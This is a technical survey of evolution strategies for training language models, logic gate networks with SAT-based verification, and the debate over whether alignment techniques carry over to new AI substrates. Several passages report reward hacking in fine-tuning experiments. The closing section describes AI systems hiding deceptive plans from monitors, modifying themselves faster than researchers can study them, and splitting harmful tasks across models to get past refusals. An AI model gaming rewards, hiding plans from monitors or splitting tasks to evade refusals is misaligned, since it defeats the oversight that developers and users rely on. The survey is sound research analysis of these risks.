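With r = 1, this takes 8,192 numbers. If M is the original matrix and u the input to the layer, each copy computes

(M + σE)u = Mu + (σ/√r) · A(Bᵀu)

All the copies share M, so a graphics processor can compute the first term for a whole batch at once, and the second term adds very little work. Sarkar and colleagues report that, with large populations, this made training billion-parameter models about a hundred times faster, with training reaching up to 91% of the speed of running the model without training it.

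Each copy's change is restricted to r directions, but the total update adds up the changes from all the copies, so 4,096 copies with r = 1 are enough to change every direction of the matrix in the example. The machines exchange only scores, because each can regenerate the others' noise from a shared random seed.

### A language model made of 8-bit integers

To show what this allows, Sarkar and colleagues designed a small recurrent language model that stores all its weights as 8-bit integers and uses only integer arithmetic, even in training. It has six layers, a width of 256 and, by their formula, about 4.9 million parameters. It has no activation functions, and its only nonlinearity comes from the limits of the number format, since any result above 127 becomes 127.

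EGGROLL updates weights in a way that avoids the high-precision master weights that BitNet needed. It tests each random change in both directions and records which direction did better. It then combines these results for each weight and moves the weight by one whole step only if the combined result exceeds a threshold.

The largest run used 1,048,576 copies, which shared 16 text sequences per update. The model reached 3.40 bits per byte on held-out text, compared with 3.58 for a transformer of the same depth and width trained by backpropagation. Lower is better, and assigning equal probability to all 256 byte values would score 8.

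This comparison is a poor test of ES against backpropagation, for several reasons:

- The transformer used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Developers normally train transformers with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight and usually works much better.
- The two models have different architectures, so the training method may not explain the gap.
- The largest ES run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the transformer.
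- Both models were tiny and predicted text badly. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that knowing just the previous character is enough to predict simple English text at about 3.3 bits per character.

The gap is modest. A score of 3.40 is equivalent to choosing among 10.6 equally likely bytes at each step, and 3.58 to choosing among 12.0. The experiment shows that ES can train an integer language model from scratch, stably and without a surrogate, but not that ES would be a sensible way to train a large one.

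Sarkar and colleagues also applied EGGROLL to an existing 7-billion-parameter model, RWKV-7, after rounding its main weights to 8 bits. The rounded model could not solve any of the GSM8K maths problems. They then trained it to match the original model's next-token probabilities on worked solutions, and it could again solve some of the problems. This run kept the optimizer state and some smaller parameters in bf16, so it did not use integers alone.

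### How gradient-free is it?

The ES update estimates the gradient of the smoothed score F, although ES is often called gradient-free. Sarkar and colleagues prove that the update can also approach the gradient of the original score f as the number of weights, d, grows, provided the noise σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. A random change to d weights has a length of about σ√d, so this condition keeps the copies close to the original even as d grows.

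A simple function shows why the condition matters:

f(x) = x₁ + ½ x₁ · (x₂² + … + x_d²)

At zero, the slope with respect to x₁ is 1. Each squared term averages σ² under the noise, so the ES slope is 1 + σ²(d − 1)/2. With σ = 0.001, this is 1.0005 for a thousand weights but about 501 for a billion. As d grows, the extra term vanishes if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d, but the ES slope can grow without limit if σ shrinks more slowly. Sarkar and colleagues prove the same pattern for cubic functions in general. Their low-rank version also approaches the ordinary gradient, under stricter conditions.

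The theorem allows jumps in f but requires f to be smooth within some small distance of the current weights. A threshold unit meets this condition unless its sum is exactly at the threshold, but the gradient that ES approaches is then zero. In the table above, shrinking the noise from 1 to 0.1 brings the ES estimate to this true gradient, which can't guide training. ES can train a network of threshold units only while the noise is large enough to push their sums across the thresholds, which is outside the small-noise limit that the theorem describes.

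"Backpropagation-free" is therefore a more accurate name. On an ordinary smooth network with small enough noise, ES noisily follows the same slope that backpropagation computes. ES can also follow a slope on a discrete network, where backpropagation can't compute it.

The theorem also describes the average update over infinitely many copies. With 30 copies of a model with 4 billion weights, the update's cosine with the true gradient would be only about √(30 / 4,000,000,000), or 0.00009, even if the score were perfectly linear. Nearly all of that update would be random movement. In 2026, the main dispute about ES became whether this random movement does any harm.

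### Fine-tuning and reward hacking

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan et al., 2025) applied ES to all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using just 30 copies per update. The main task, Countdown, asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target from given numbers. ES beat GRPO and PPO, an older policy-gradient method, on all seven models. ES raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 31.2% to 66.8%, compared with 55.1% for PPO and 54.2% for the better of two GRPO settings.

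Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on two of the smaller models, using the same ES code but a different implementation of GRPO:

| Countdown accuracy | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
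| Llama 3.2 1B, Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

The GRPO scores differ more between the two studies than the ES scores do, so much of ES's original advantage may reflect how well each team ran GRPO. Both studies support the weaker claim that ES with very few copies can fine-tune a language model about as well as some versions of reinforcement learning.

Qiu and colleagues also tested for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. They rewarded Qwen2.5 7B for answers close in length to the shortest correct answer, such as "Red" for a question asking for a primary colour, without checking whether the answers were right. When trained using GRPO with no KL penalty or a very weak one, the model sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. A stronger penalty prevented this. Qiu and colleagues used no penalty with ES and saw no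 hacking in four runs at each of two settings, although the average reward was about as high.

They suggest that this happens because ES favours weights whose neighbours also score well, and a hacked solution usually lacks good neighbours. This explanation is plausible for a fragile trick such as printing one odd symbol. It's less convincing for a broad flaw in a learned reward model, such as a preference for flattering answers, because thousands of slightly different models could exploit it. The experiment used a fixed rule about length, so it didn't test this kind of flaw.

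*ESSA* (Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov et al., 2025) comes closer to ordinary RLHF. It first fine-tunes LoRA adapters on example answers, then splits each adapter matrix into fixed directions and a few singular values, which set the strength of each direction. Evolution adjusts only the singular values. Rank-8 adapters on four attention matrices in each of Qwen2.5 7B's 28 layers have 28 × 4 × 2 × 8 = 1,792 singular values, few enough for an older form of ES that also learns which values to change together.

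| Method | GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B | IFEval, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples only | 72.3% | 45.1% |
| GRPO on adapters | 82.3% | 48.3% |
| PPO on adapters | 79.1% | 55.9% |
| ESSA | 86.7% | 55.5% |
| GRPO on all weights | 87.0% | 69.2% |

On instruction-following, changing a few thousand numbers worked clearly less well than training the whole model. Korotyshova and colleagues also used learned reward models on two sets of human preference data, and report that ESSA matched or beat GRPO on adapters. Higher scores from a reward model could come from better answers or from exploiting the reward model's errors, so independent human ratings would be stronger evidence.

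ESSA needs only forward runs, so it works directly on models with 4-bit weights. Korotyshova and colleagues report that accuracy was about 1 percentage point lower than with 16-bit weights, and they fitted a 72-billion-parameter model on a single 80 GB graphics processor. But ESSA keeps the rounded weights frozen. Gradient-based training can also adjust adapters around frozen 4-bit weights, so ESSA saves memory here but doesn't make a new kind of training possible. In the integer experiments with EGGROLL, ES did change the rounded weights themselves.

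### Training models to report what they know

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) used ES for a goal closer to honesty. They asked models factual questions and, in a separate conversation, asked whether they knew each answer. A copy earned one point for a correct answer and one for a report that matched whether its answer was correct. If only the report were rewarded, a model could earn the point by answering every question wrongly and truthfully saying it didn't know. Park and colleagues call this reward hacking and cite an experiment in support, so they evidently think it can happen under ES too.

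They measured self-knowledge with a statistic from psychology:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often the model says it knows the answer when its answer is right, and the false alarm rate is how often it says so when its answer is wrong. Φ⁻¹ converts each rate into a position on a bell curve. Always saying yes doesn't improve a model's score, though it could if the score were a simple count of matching reports.

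Before training, Qwen2.5 1.5B claimed to know the answer to 58% of the questions it got right and 50% of those it got wrong. These published rates give a d′ of 0.20. After training, the first rate was still 58%, but the second had fallen to 23%, which raised d′ to 0.93. Four other models with up to 7 billion parameters started with a d′ between 0.04 and 0.64 and finished between 0.89 and 1.02. Three large proprietary models scored between 0.68 and 0.95 without this training.

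The improvement also appeared in settings the training had not covered. When a single prompt allowed "I don't know" as an answer, Qwen2.5 3B chose correctly between answering and abstaining 78.1% of the time, up from 59.9%. Park and colleagues also taught a model invented facts, then ran the ES training on real facts only. The model's d′ on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65, so it wasn't just recognising familiar topics.

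They argue that this goal suits ES because backpropagation can't compute gradients across separate conversations, but this overstates the obstacle. A policy gradient uses the score only as a number, so a developer could compute one joint score and use it to reinforce the answers in both conversations. ES does make it simple to score a model's behaviour as a whole, and this is one of the few experiments to apply ES to something resembling an alignment goal.

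### Forgetting and random drift

In January 2026, Abdi and colleagues reported that training a model with ES damaged its other abilities. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on 200 Countdown problems and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. Countdown accuracy stopped improving after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, ending about 10% below its best value. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable with GRPO. After 500 updates, ES had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had. The study covered one model, one training task and one test of forgetting.

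Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, offered an explanation in April. Most directions in a language model's weight space hardly affect the reward, so ES receives no useful signal along them and wanders at random. With T updates, the expected distance is

distance ≈ α · √(d · T / N)

They trained Qwen3-4B on four tasks in turn, with 100 updates per task, 30 copies and α = 0.00075. Putting those values and 4 billion weights into the formula gives the first column below:

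| After task | Random walk | ES, measured | GRPO, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.6 | 87.3 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 122.5 | 122.8 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 173.2 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

The match is almost exact. Because ES rescales the scores at every update, it would have moved the weights about as far if the scores had been random. The distance therefore reflects how long ES ran and with how many copies, but is almost no evidence of how much the model learned. Using four times as many copies would halve the distance.

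The drift did modest harm here. ES's accuracy on MMLU fell from 77.5% to 73.8% over the four tasks, while GRPO's rose to 78.3%. On IFEval, however, ES gained 2.2 points while GRPO lost 1.3. Running ES for 300 updates per task instead of 100 raised scores on each task but clearly damaged what the model had learned from earlier ones.

Ba, Zheng and colleagues disputed the link between distance and forgetting in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (August 2026). ES moved their four models 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did, yet the models mostly kept their performance on other tasks. The researchers attribute the January result to overfitting on a small training set. That explanation is consistent with their main results, which came from much larger sets, but they don't describe rerunning the January experiment with more data.

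Their evidence also depends on the measure they emphasise, Pass@32, which counts a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeds. On single attempts, Qwen2.5 7B got slightly worse at four of the five tasks it had not been trained on, and even at GSM8K, which it had been trained on (from 91.8% to 91.0%). These losses are too small to be called catastrophic. The three studies together suggest that training with ES can cause forgetting, and that the length of training and the amount of data matter more than the distance alone.

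### More varied answers

Two August studies agree on another difference from GRPO. A model trained with ES usually improves less on its first attempt but is more likely to find a correct answer in many attempts. Ba and colleagues gave both methods about the same amount of computation:

| Model and training data | Measure | Before | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K | Pass@1 | 44.1% | 47.1% | 45.9% |
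| | Pass@32 | 78.6% | 77.0% | 80.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, DeepScaleR | Pass@1 | 47.7% | 52.9% | 49.9% |
| | Pass@32 | 77.4% | 78.0% | 78.9% |

Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, found the same pattern in models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. A model could stay varied because it had learned little, so they also counted problems gained and lost. Across three maths tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with ES solved 84 problems that the original model had failed and failed 24 that the original had solved, while reinforcement learning gained 52 and lost 106.

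Hayes and colleagues work at Cognizant AI Lab, where the original ES study was also done. For this model and the larger ones, they compared ES with public checkpoints that other teams had trained, so the gap may partly reflect different training recipes. The problems are also all in maths, so losing few of them is not evidence that ES preserves other abilities, such as refusing harmful requests.

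Varied outputs could even be a disadvantage when a model should refuse. If a model answers a dangerous request 1% of the time, someone who tries 128 times has about a 72% chance of getting an answer. Reinforcement learning tends to eliminate rare outputs, which hurts when searching for a proof but may help here. None of these studies measured how often an ES-trained model answers harmful requests over repeated attempts.

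### What the training leaves inside

Most language models trained with ES are still ordinary transformers, so probes, steering vectors and gradient-based attribution run on them without modification. But no published study appears to have probed or steered one, so it is unknown whether concepts keep the same directions after ES training.

Some evidence suggests that they do. Steering vectors kept nearly the same direction after 4-bit rounding, which, like ES, makes small changes to every weight. In Ba and colleagues' experiments, ES moved the models by only 2% to 4% of the length of their weight vectors. Hoy and colleagues also found that mixing the weights of an ES model and a GRPO model in any proportion caused no sharp drop in accuracy, which would be unlikely if the two models had incompatible internal representations.

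Two teams tested which weight changes matter. Park and colleagues applied only the largest 10% of the changes to Qwen2.5 1.5B and recovered about 75% of its gain in self-knowledge, while the smallest half added almost nothing. They suggest that a specialised subnetwork may be responsible for the gain. Ba and colleagues likewise discarded most of the small changes with little loss in performance.

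This is weaker evidence for a subnetwork than it seems. Suppose the changes were Gaussian noise plus a faint useful signal spread evenly over all the weights. The largest 10% of changes would carry about 44% of the signal, and the smallest half only about 7%. The finding about the smallest half is therefore what we would expect if the signal were spread evenly. The 75% figure is higher than 44%, but the gain may level off before the whole signal is restored.

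Ba and colleagues also found that the largest ES changes were mostly in normalization weights and attention layers, and suggested that ES adapts the model through those parts. In one model, 144 weights shared the largest change, exactly 0.015625, which is the gap between neighbouring bf16 numbers in the range 2 to 4. If the weights were stored in bf16, large weights could change only in coarse steps like this one, so the concentration of large changes in those parts may partly reflect the number format.

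*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) makes a bolder claim about evolved networks, based on small networks that each draw a single image. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose which images to breed, and others learned by SGD to draw the same images. The outputs matched, but the networks' internal representations looked very different. Kumar and colleagues describe the SGD networks as having a "fractured entangled representation". In such a network, separate parts might draw the two halves of a symmetrical face, and changing one feature might distort others. The evolved networks largely lacked this problem and came closer to using one part for each feature.

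If large models are as disorganised as the SGD-trained networks in this experiment, a single direction for honesty might capture only a fragment of the concept. But those networks were very different from language models. Each drew one image and had no other examples to generalise to, so SGD was under little pressure to find a tidy solution. The two methods also differed in more than the training rule, since Picbreeder had no fixed target, relied on human taste and let the networks grow new parts. ES for language models has a fixed reward and a fixed architecture, and usually starts from weights already trained by backpropagation, so there is no good reason to expect it to produce networks as tidy as Picbreeder's.

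Evolution can also produce designs that are harder to understand. In 1996 Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. The method scored each design on the physical chip, which had no clock to synchronize its parts. The final circuit worked and used fewer than 40 of the 100 available cells. Some of those cells had no wired path to the output, yet holding them at a constant value made the circuit perform worse. They apparently acted through physical effects that the circuit diagram did not show, such as the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The design also performed worse on another part of the same chip.

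An analysis based on the diagram alone would have given those cells no credit. Thompson discovered their role by intervening on the real chip, much as researchers ablate parts of a neural network. Software usually has fewer hidden effects like this because the program specifies every operation, but number formats can introduce them. Sarkar and colleagues cite earlier work that used ES to train a network of purely linear layers to exploit floating-point rounding errors. In exact arithmetic, a stack of linear layers can do no more than a single one. The integer model that Sarkar and colleagues built relies on clipping in the same way. If it adds 100 and 60, it gets 127, while a real-valued copy would get 160. Anyone who converts such a model to real numbers to obtain gradients has to reproduce the clipping, or the attributions will describe a different network.

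## Networks made of logic gates

A logic gate network has no weights and does no arithmetic, unlike the 8-bit integer model that evolution strategies trained. Each unit is a gate, such as AND or XOR, that takes two bits and returns one, and training decides only which gate goes in each position. In *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022) built such networks for speed. On one processor core, their network classified more than a million handwritten digits per second with over 97.5% accuracy.

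Earlier researchers searched for circuits using genetic programming, an evolutionary method, but *From MNIST to ImageNet* (2025) notes that this method scales poorly beyond small tasks. Petersen and colleagues instead train a smooth version of the network by backpropagation, then convert it to gates.

### Training a mixture and keeping one gate

Two bits have four combinations, and a gate returns 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible gates. *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2024), which extended the design to larger image classifiers, lists two reasons why gradients can't train them directly. A gate's inputs and output are discrete, and so is the choice among the 16 gates. Training gets around both problems:

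1. Numbers between 0 and 1 replace the bits. AND becomes ab, the probability that two independent events both happen. OR becomes a + b − ab, and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab.
2. Each node holds 16 trainable numbers, which a softmax turns into probabilities p_i. The node's output is the weighted average Σ p_i f_i(a, b) over all 16 gates.
3. The last layer's nodes form one group per class, and a class's score is the sum of its group. Backpropagation adjusts the 16 numbers in every node, while the random wiring between nodes stays fixed.
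4. After training, each node keeps its likeliest gate and drops the rest. The finished network stores 4 bits per gate.

Suppose a node gives AND a probability of 0.6, OR 0.3 and XOR 0.1. The table shows its output before and after the last step:

| Inputs | Mixture | AND only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

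The last row can occur only during training, because every value in the finished network is 0 or 1. If a class score is the sum of 100 nodes like this one, and each has inputs 1 and 0, the score falls from 40 to 0 when the gates become fixed.

### The accuracy lost at conversion

On handwritten digits, Petersen and colleagues lost less than 0.1% of accuracy at this step, because most nodes had already converged on one gate. *Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger loss of about 3% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The loss grew with network depth. After training, 49.81% of the nodes in the paper's 12-layer network were still about as far from converging on one gate as newly initialised nodes.

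To fix this, Yousefi and colleagues make each node pick a single gate in the forward pass and use the mixture only to compute gradients, as the straight-through estimator does for rounded weights. They also add random noise to the choice, so that a node sometimes tries its less likely gates. These changes cut the loss by 98% and made training 4.5 times faster. They credit the noise with steering training towards solutions that tolerate small changes, and the single-gate forward pass with closing the gap further.

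Kim (2026), in *Align Forward, Adapt Backward*, disputes the role of the noise. Kim tested the two ingredients separately on black-and-white digits with a six-layer network:

| Forward pass in training | Largest gap during training | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 24% | 0.6% |
| Mixture with noise | 40% | 2.1% |
| Single gate | 0% | 0% |
| Single gate with noise | 1.1% | 0.0% |

The single gate accounts for the improvement here, and noise made the mixture worse. These figures come from the softest of five settings, though, and in the other four the plain mixture also finished with no measurable gap. Yousefi and colleagues used a deeper network and harder images, so Kim's result doesn't rule out a benefit from noise there. In both studies, using single gates during training nearly eliminated the loss. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) applies the same idea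 to the wiring, so the network being trained is already the finished circuit.

Removing the gap doesn't guarantee a good circuit. Gerlach (2026) proved in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* that choosing the most likely gates can give a poor network even when every node is almost certain. Suppose the outputs of 1,000 nodes are added together and the correct total is 10. Each node assigns a probability of 99% to the gate that always returns 0 and 1% to the gate that always returns 1, so the mixtures add up to 10. Keeping the most likely gates gives a total of 0, although setting ten of the nodes to 1 would give the correct total.

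Gerlach also compared ways of fixing the gates on CIFAR-10. The table gives the finished circuits' accuracy for three architectures:

| When the gates become fixed | Compact-S | Compact-M | TreeLogicNet-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training | 64.6% | 67.7% | 59.3% |
| All at once, partway through training | 66.4% | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| Layer by layer, as choices settle | 64.1% | 67.7% | 60.6% |
| Node by node, guided by gradients | 66.3% | 69.3% | 60.8% |
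| Single gates in training (Kim's method) | 63.3% | 68.2% | 60.0% |

The layer-by-layer method comes from *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* (2026). On Compact-S, Kim's method did worse than waiting until the end, despite having no gap from the choice of gates. The simplest early method, fixing everything at once, did about as well as the elaborate one.

### The five techniques before and after

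No published study appears to have tried RLHF, activation steering or representation engineering on a logic gate network. The table's entries are therefore inferred from how these networks work, not from experiments.

| Technique | While nodes are mixtures | After the gates become fixed | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Gradients reach the 16 numbers in each node | No slope reaches the choice of gate | Best-of-n sampling, or trying out changes of gate |
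| Activation steering | A vector can shift values between 0 and 1 | A bit can only flip or stay the same | Forcing chosen gates to 0 or 1 |
| Representation engineering | Reading and control both work | Reading works, control has the same limit as steering | Forcing the bits that best track a concept |
| Gradient-based attribution | Works | The slope carries no information | Flipping bits, or explanations from a solver |
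| Probing | Works | Works | None needed |

A developer planning preference training should do it before fixing the gates, or keep the 16 numbers for each node so that training can resume. The finished circuit doesn't record how close any node came to being assigned a different gate, much as BitNet's ternary release omits the master weights.

Steering is less precise in these networks because a gate can output only 0 or 1. Suppose a gate outputs 1 on 80% of honest answers and 30% of dishonest ones. The difference of means is 0.5, but an experimenter can't add 0.5 to a bit. They could instead force the gate to 1, and vary the strength of steering by changing how many gates they force.

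Engineers already fix gates to constant values to shrink a circuit until it fits on a chip. *Two-Stage Unit Tying for Simplifying Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* reports that the usual scores for deciding which parts of a network to remove are unreliable for choosing which gates to fix. Anyone choosing gates to ablate or steer may therefore need to test the gates directly.

Probes can read bits as easily as decimals, but they may miss information that the circuit uses. For example, if two bits are independent and each is 1 half the time, neither alone helps predict their XOR, and a linear probe on both can do no better than output a probability of 50% every time. The next layer can compute the XOR with one gate. In Kim's networks, XOR and its opposite made up 6% to 11% of the gates, depending on the training method. A probe that also reads products of pairs of bits would solve this case,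 but it would need many more inputs.

Gradients computed before the gates are fixed may be unreliable for analyzing the finished circuit. Gerlach estimated the effect of switching a node from its mixture to a single gate by multiplying the gradient by the change in the node's output, as attribution patching does. Switching to the most likely gate usually changed the node's output by only about 0.002, and the estimates ranked the true effects fairly well, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.99 depending on the layer. Switching to the gate with the best estimated effect changed the output by about 0.65, and the correlations fell to between −0.63 and 0.45, so in many layers the estimates tended to rank the effects backwards. Changes in a finished circuit are larger still, because flipping a bit changes it by 1.

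### Measuring influence by flipping bits

Flipping an input bit and rerunning the circuit shows directly whether that bit mattered for that input. Averaging over many inputs gives the bit's influence on the function f:

influence of bit i = share of inputs x for which f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped)

Flipping one input of an AND gate changes the output only when the other input is 1, so each input has an influence of ½ if all four input combinations are equally common. Flipping either input of an XOR gate always changes the output, so each input has an influence of 1.

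For a black-and-white digit with 784 pixels, the test needs 785 runs, one on the original image and one for each flipped pixel. Petersen and colleagues pack 64 inputs into one 64-bit integer and process them together, so the test needs only 13 batches. At a million images per second, it takes less than a millisecond.

In colour images, several bits encode each brightness value, so flipping one bit can produce an invalid code. With three thresholds, the valid codes are 000, 100, 110 and 111. Flipping the last bit of 100 gives 101, which no real image can produce. A sensible test therefore moves the value to a neighbouring code, such as 110.

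Single flips can also miss bits that back each other up. If both inputs to an OR gate are 1, flipping either one changes nothing, while flipping both changes the output. *Interpretable DNFs* (2025) defines two kinds of explanation that handle such cases:

- An abductive explanation is a minimal set of bits that guarantees the answer, whatever values the other bits take. For the OR gate, either input is enough by itself.
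- A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of bits whose change can alter the answer. For the OR gate, it contains both inputs.

An explanation that lists enough inputs to change an answer can differ greatly in size from one that lists enough inputs to guarantee it. If a function reports whether the number of 1s is even, changing any single bit alters the answer, but guaranteeing the answer requires fixing every bit. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes how to compute such explanations from a logical description of the model, without using gradients.

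A researcher may be able to read the reasoning of a small circuit directly. *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks* (2024) trains networks from which people can extract logical rules. A network with millions of gates would still have exact rules, but too many for anyone to read.

### Proving that no input changes the answer

Testing every combination of flipped bits soon becomes impractical. There are about 2.4 trillion ways to flip exactly five pixels in a 784-pixel image of a digit, and checking them all at a million images per second would take about four weeks. A SAT solver avoids most of that work. It takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist.

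To use one, a researcher first translates each gate into short conditions. For c = a AND b, these are

(not c or a), (not c or b), (c or not a or not b)

The researcher then adds the conditions that the input lies in a given set, such as all images within five flips of the original, and that the circuit's answer differs from the original answer. If the solver finds values that satisfy all the conditions, they are a counterexample. If it proves that no such values exist, no input in the set changes the answer.

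The circuit (x₁ AND x₂) OR x₃ outputs 1 when all three bits are 1. Changing the output to 0 requires flipping x₃ and at least one of x₁ and x₂. We therefore know, without running the circuit, that flipping any one bit leaves the output unchanged.

*Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) argues that logic gate networks suit this approach because they replace multiplications with Boolean gates and have few connections. A solver can check fairness as well as robustness. In its simplest form, fairness means that any two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex, receive the same answer.

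Researchers had earlier applied SAT solvers to binarized networks, whose weights and activations take only two values. A 2021 survey, *Robust Machine Learning Systems*, reported that some techniques could handle fewer than 10 neurons and others up to 20,000. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) cites a logic gate network with just under 29 million gates that reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Gate and neuron counts aren't directly comparable, because a gate has only two inputs and a neuron usually has many more.

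*Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) describes a solver that outputs a proof that a separate program can check. This is useful because verification tools have repeatedly given wrong answers in annual competitions. In tests, the solver produced fully checked results for 99% of yes-or-no questions about robustness, compared with 62% for the best earlier method, and ran nine times faster than earlier certified solvers. On the harder task of counting how many inputs in a set change the network's answer, it produced fully checked results for 86% of questions, up from 4%.

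Faster solvers can't remove the difficulty altogether. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) proves that one such problem, deciding whether covering part of an image can change the network's classification, is NP-complete. No known method solves every case in a time that stays manageable as the network grows.

### The distance to a language model

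Researchers have mostly used logic gate networks to classify images. *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also lists image compression and restoration among the applications. The closest work to a language model is *Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025), which trained a recurrent version to translate English into German. No general-purpose language model made of logic gates appears to exist.

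One obstacle is that these networks are hard to scale up. Training stores 16 numbers per gate and evaluates all 16 possible functions, and Yousefi and colleagues write that training on even CIFAR-10 can take days to weeks. Park and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off as they widened a network, because the added groups of gates increasingly duplicated one another. They made the groups more varied and raised accuracy by sending each input to only one of several groups, much as a mixture-of-experts router does.

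The output layer is another obstacle. With 100 gates per class, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need 5 million gates in the last layer alone. A circuit could output a token's number in 16 bits instead, but then it would not give each token a probability, and policy-gradient training and DPO both need those probabilities.

### Why "harmless" is not a provable property

Even if someone built a language model from gates and solvers could handle it, a proof would still need a precise statement to prove. *SoK: Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (2026) explains that verification determines whether any input within a declared set can change a component's output, so someone has to declare the set and define what counts as a change.

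Robustness and fairness can each be written as a line of logic. Satisfying these definitions can still mean little, since a network that gives everyone the same answer is perfectly robust and fair. Nobody has a formula for whether a text would help someone do harm, which often depends on who is reading and what they already know. The set of inputs to check is also hard to define. Flipping one bit of a token's number usually produces an unrelated word, so "all prompts within five flips" would leave out most rewordings of a dangerous request.

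A developer could train a classifier to recognise harmful text, build it from gates as well, and prove that the model never produces anything the classifier flags. The proof would be valid, but it would not rule out harmful answers that the classifier misses. Narrower properties are easier to state precisely, for example that the model never outputs any of a thousand listed passwords, or that it gives the same refusal to a fixed request whichever of 500 chemical names appears in it.

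## The dispute over whether alignment research carries over to other kinds of AI

Researchers disagree about whether today's alignment research would help with a very different kind of AI. Few such systems exist yet, so their answers are partly predictions. Some expect much of the research to carry over. Others think it depends too heavily on how current systems are built, and a third group recommends looking for principles general enough to still apply if the design changes.

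### The case that much carries over

The optimistic argument is about a future system that gets its abilities differently from today's large language models (LLMs). It might learn mainly by updating a memory bank, rely on a symbolic reasoning program, or learn to act before it learns much about the world. The argument assumes that the system is at least as capable as current LLMs but not vastly superhuman, and that developers can train it to do specific things.

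Behavioural evaluations, such as tests for deception or dangerous skills, should carry over unchanged because they need only inputs and outputs. Researchers could also repeat many existing experiments, such as giving a system a hidden goal and checking which auditing methods uncover it.

Optimists also expect sparse decomposition to work. This means breaking a system's activity into many components, only a few of which are active at once, as sparse autoencoders do. They give three reasons:

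- A general system knows far more than any one task requires, so only a few components should matter at a time.
- People can follow a handful of active components more easily than thousands.
- Different systems may learn similar representations, which would let researchers translate an unfamiliar component into one they know from LLMs.

They think activation steering and representation engineering might transfer too, but see no principled reason to expect it.

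The second reason explains why researchers would want a sparse description, but not why one should exist. The first is stronger, but a component doesn't have to be a direction in activation space. If a logic gate network stores a concept as the XOR of two bits, a sparse autoencoder can't represent it with a single direction, because it reconstructs activations by adding directions together. Access to the network is less of a problem, since a sparse autoencoder learns from recorded activations and doesn't need gradients through the network.

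So far, steering has transferred better than this argument would suggest, since the usual method worked on Mamba and RWKV. But both are differentiable and dense, so these results leave open whether steering would work on a network of bits.

A more serious weakness, which the optimists themselves point out, is that a test could reliably detect sycophancy in LLMs and run without problems on another system, but fail to predict how that other system behaves. They also concede that research on written reasoning transfers poorly to systems that don't write their reasoning down.

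### The case that techniques depend on their substrate

Critics say that mechanistic safety research, which looks inside networks for the causes of behaviour, assumes that the structure of AI systems will stay stable enough for the same techniques to keep working as the systems become more capable. They say it also assumes that knowledge of this structure supports reliable claims about safety.

These critics use "substrate" to mean the programmable environment in which a system runs. They draw on the neuroscientist David Marr, who in 1982 distinguished between what a system computes, the method it uses and the physical device that carries out the method. A cash register, for example, computes sums, uses base 10 and may carry out the method with gears. The critics' term covers both the method and the physical device.

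Two substrates can support the same computation and still require different expertise. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, can in principle run any program an ordinary computer can. But knowing how a complex program works on the grid would help little in debugging the equivalent program on a laptop.

The critics describe several ways in which a change of substrate could defeat existing techniques:

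- Developers give a model tools and external memory. A probe that detected plans inside the model may miss a plan stored partly outside it.
- People or AI systems invent a new architecture or new hardware. An automated designer may ignore whether people can understand the result, as in Thompson's evolved circuit.
- A system modifies itself faster than researchers can study it.
- Pressure from a monitor leads a system to represent a deceptive plan in abstract terms that the monitor doesn't recognise.
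- Several systems each handle a harmless-looking part of a harmful task. Attackers can already divide a task between a strong model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that doesn't.

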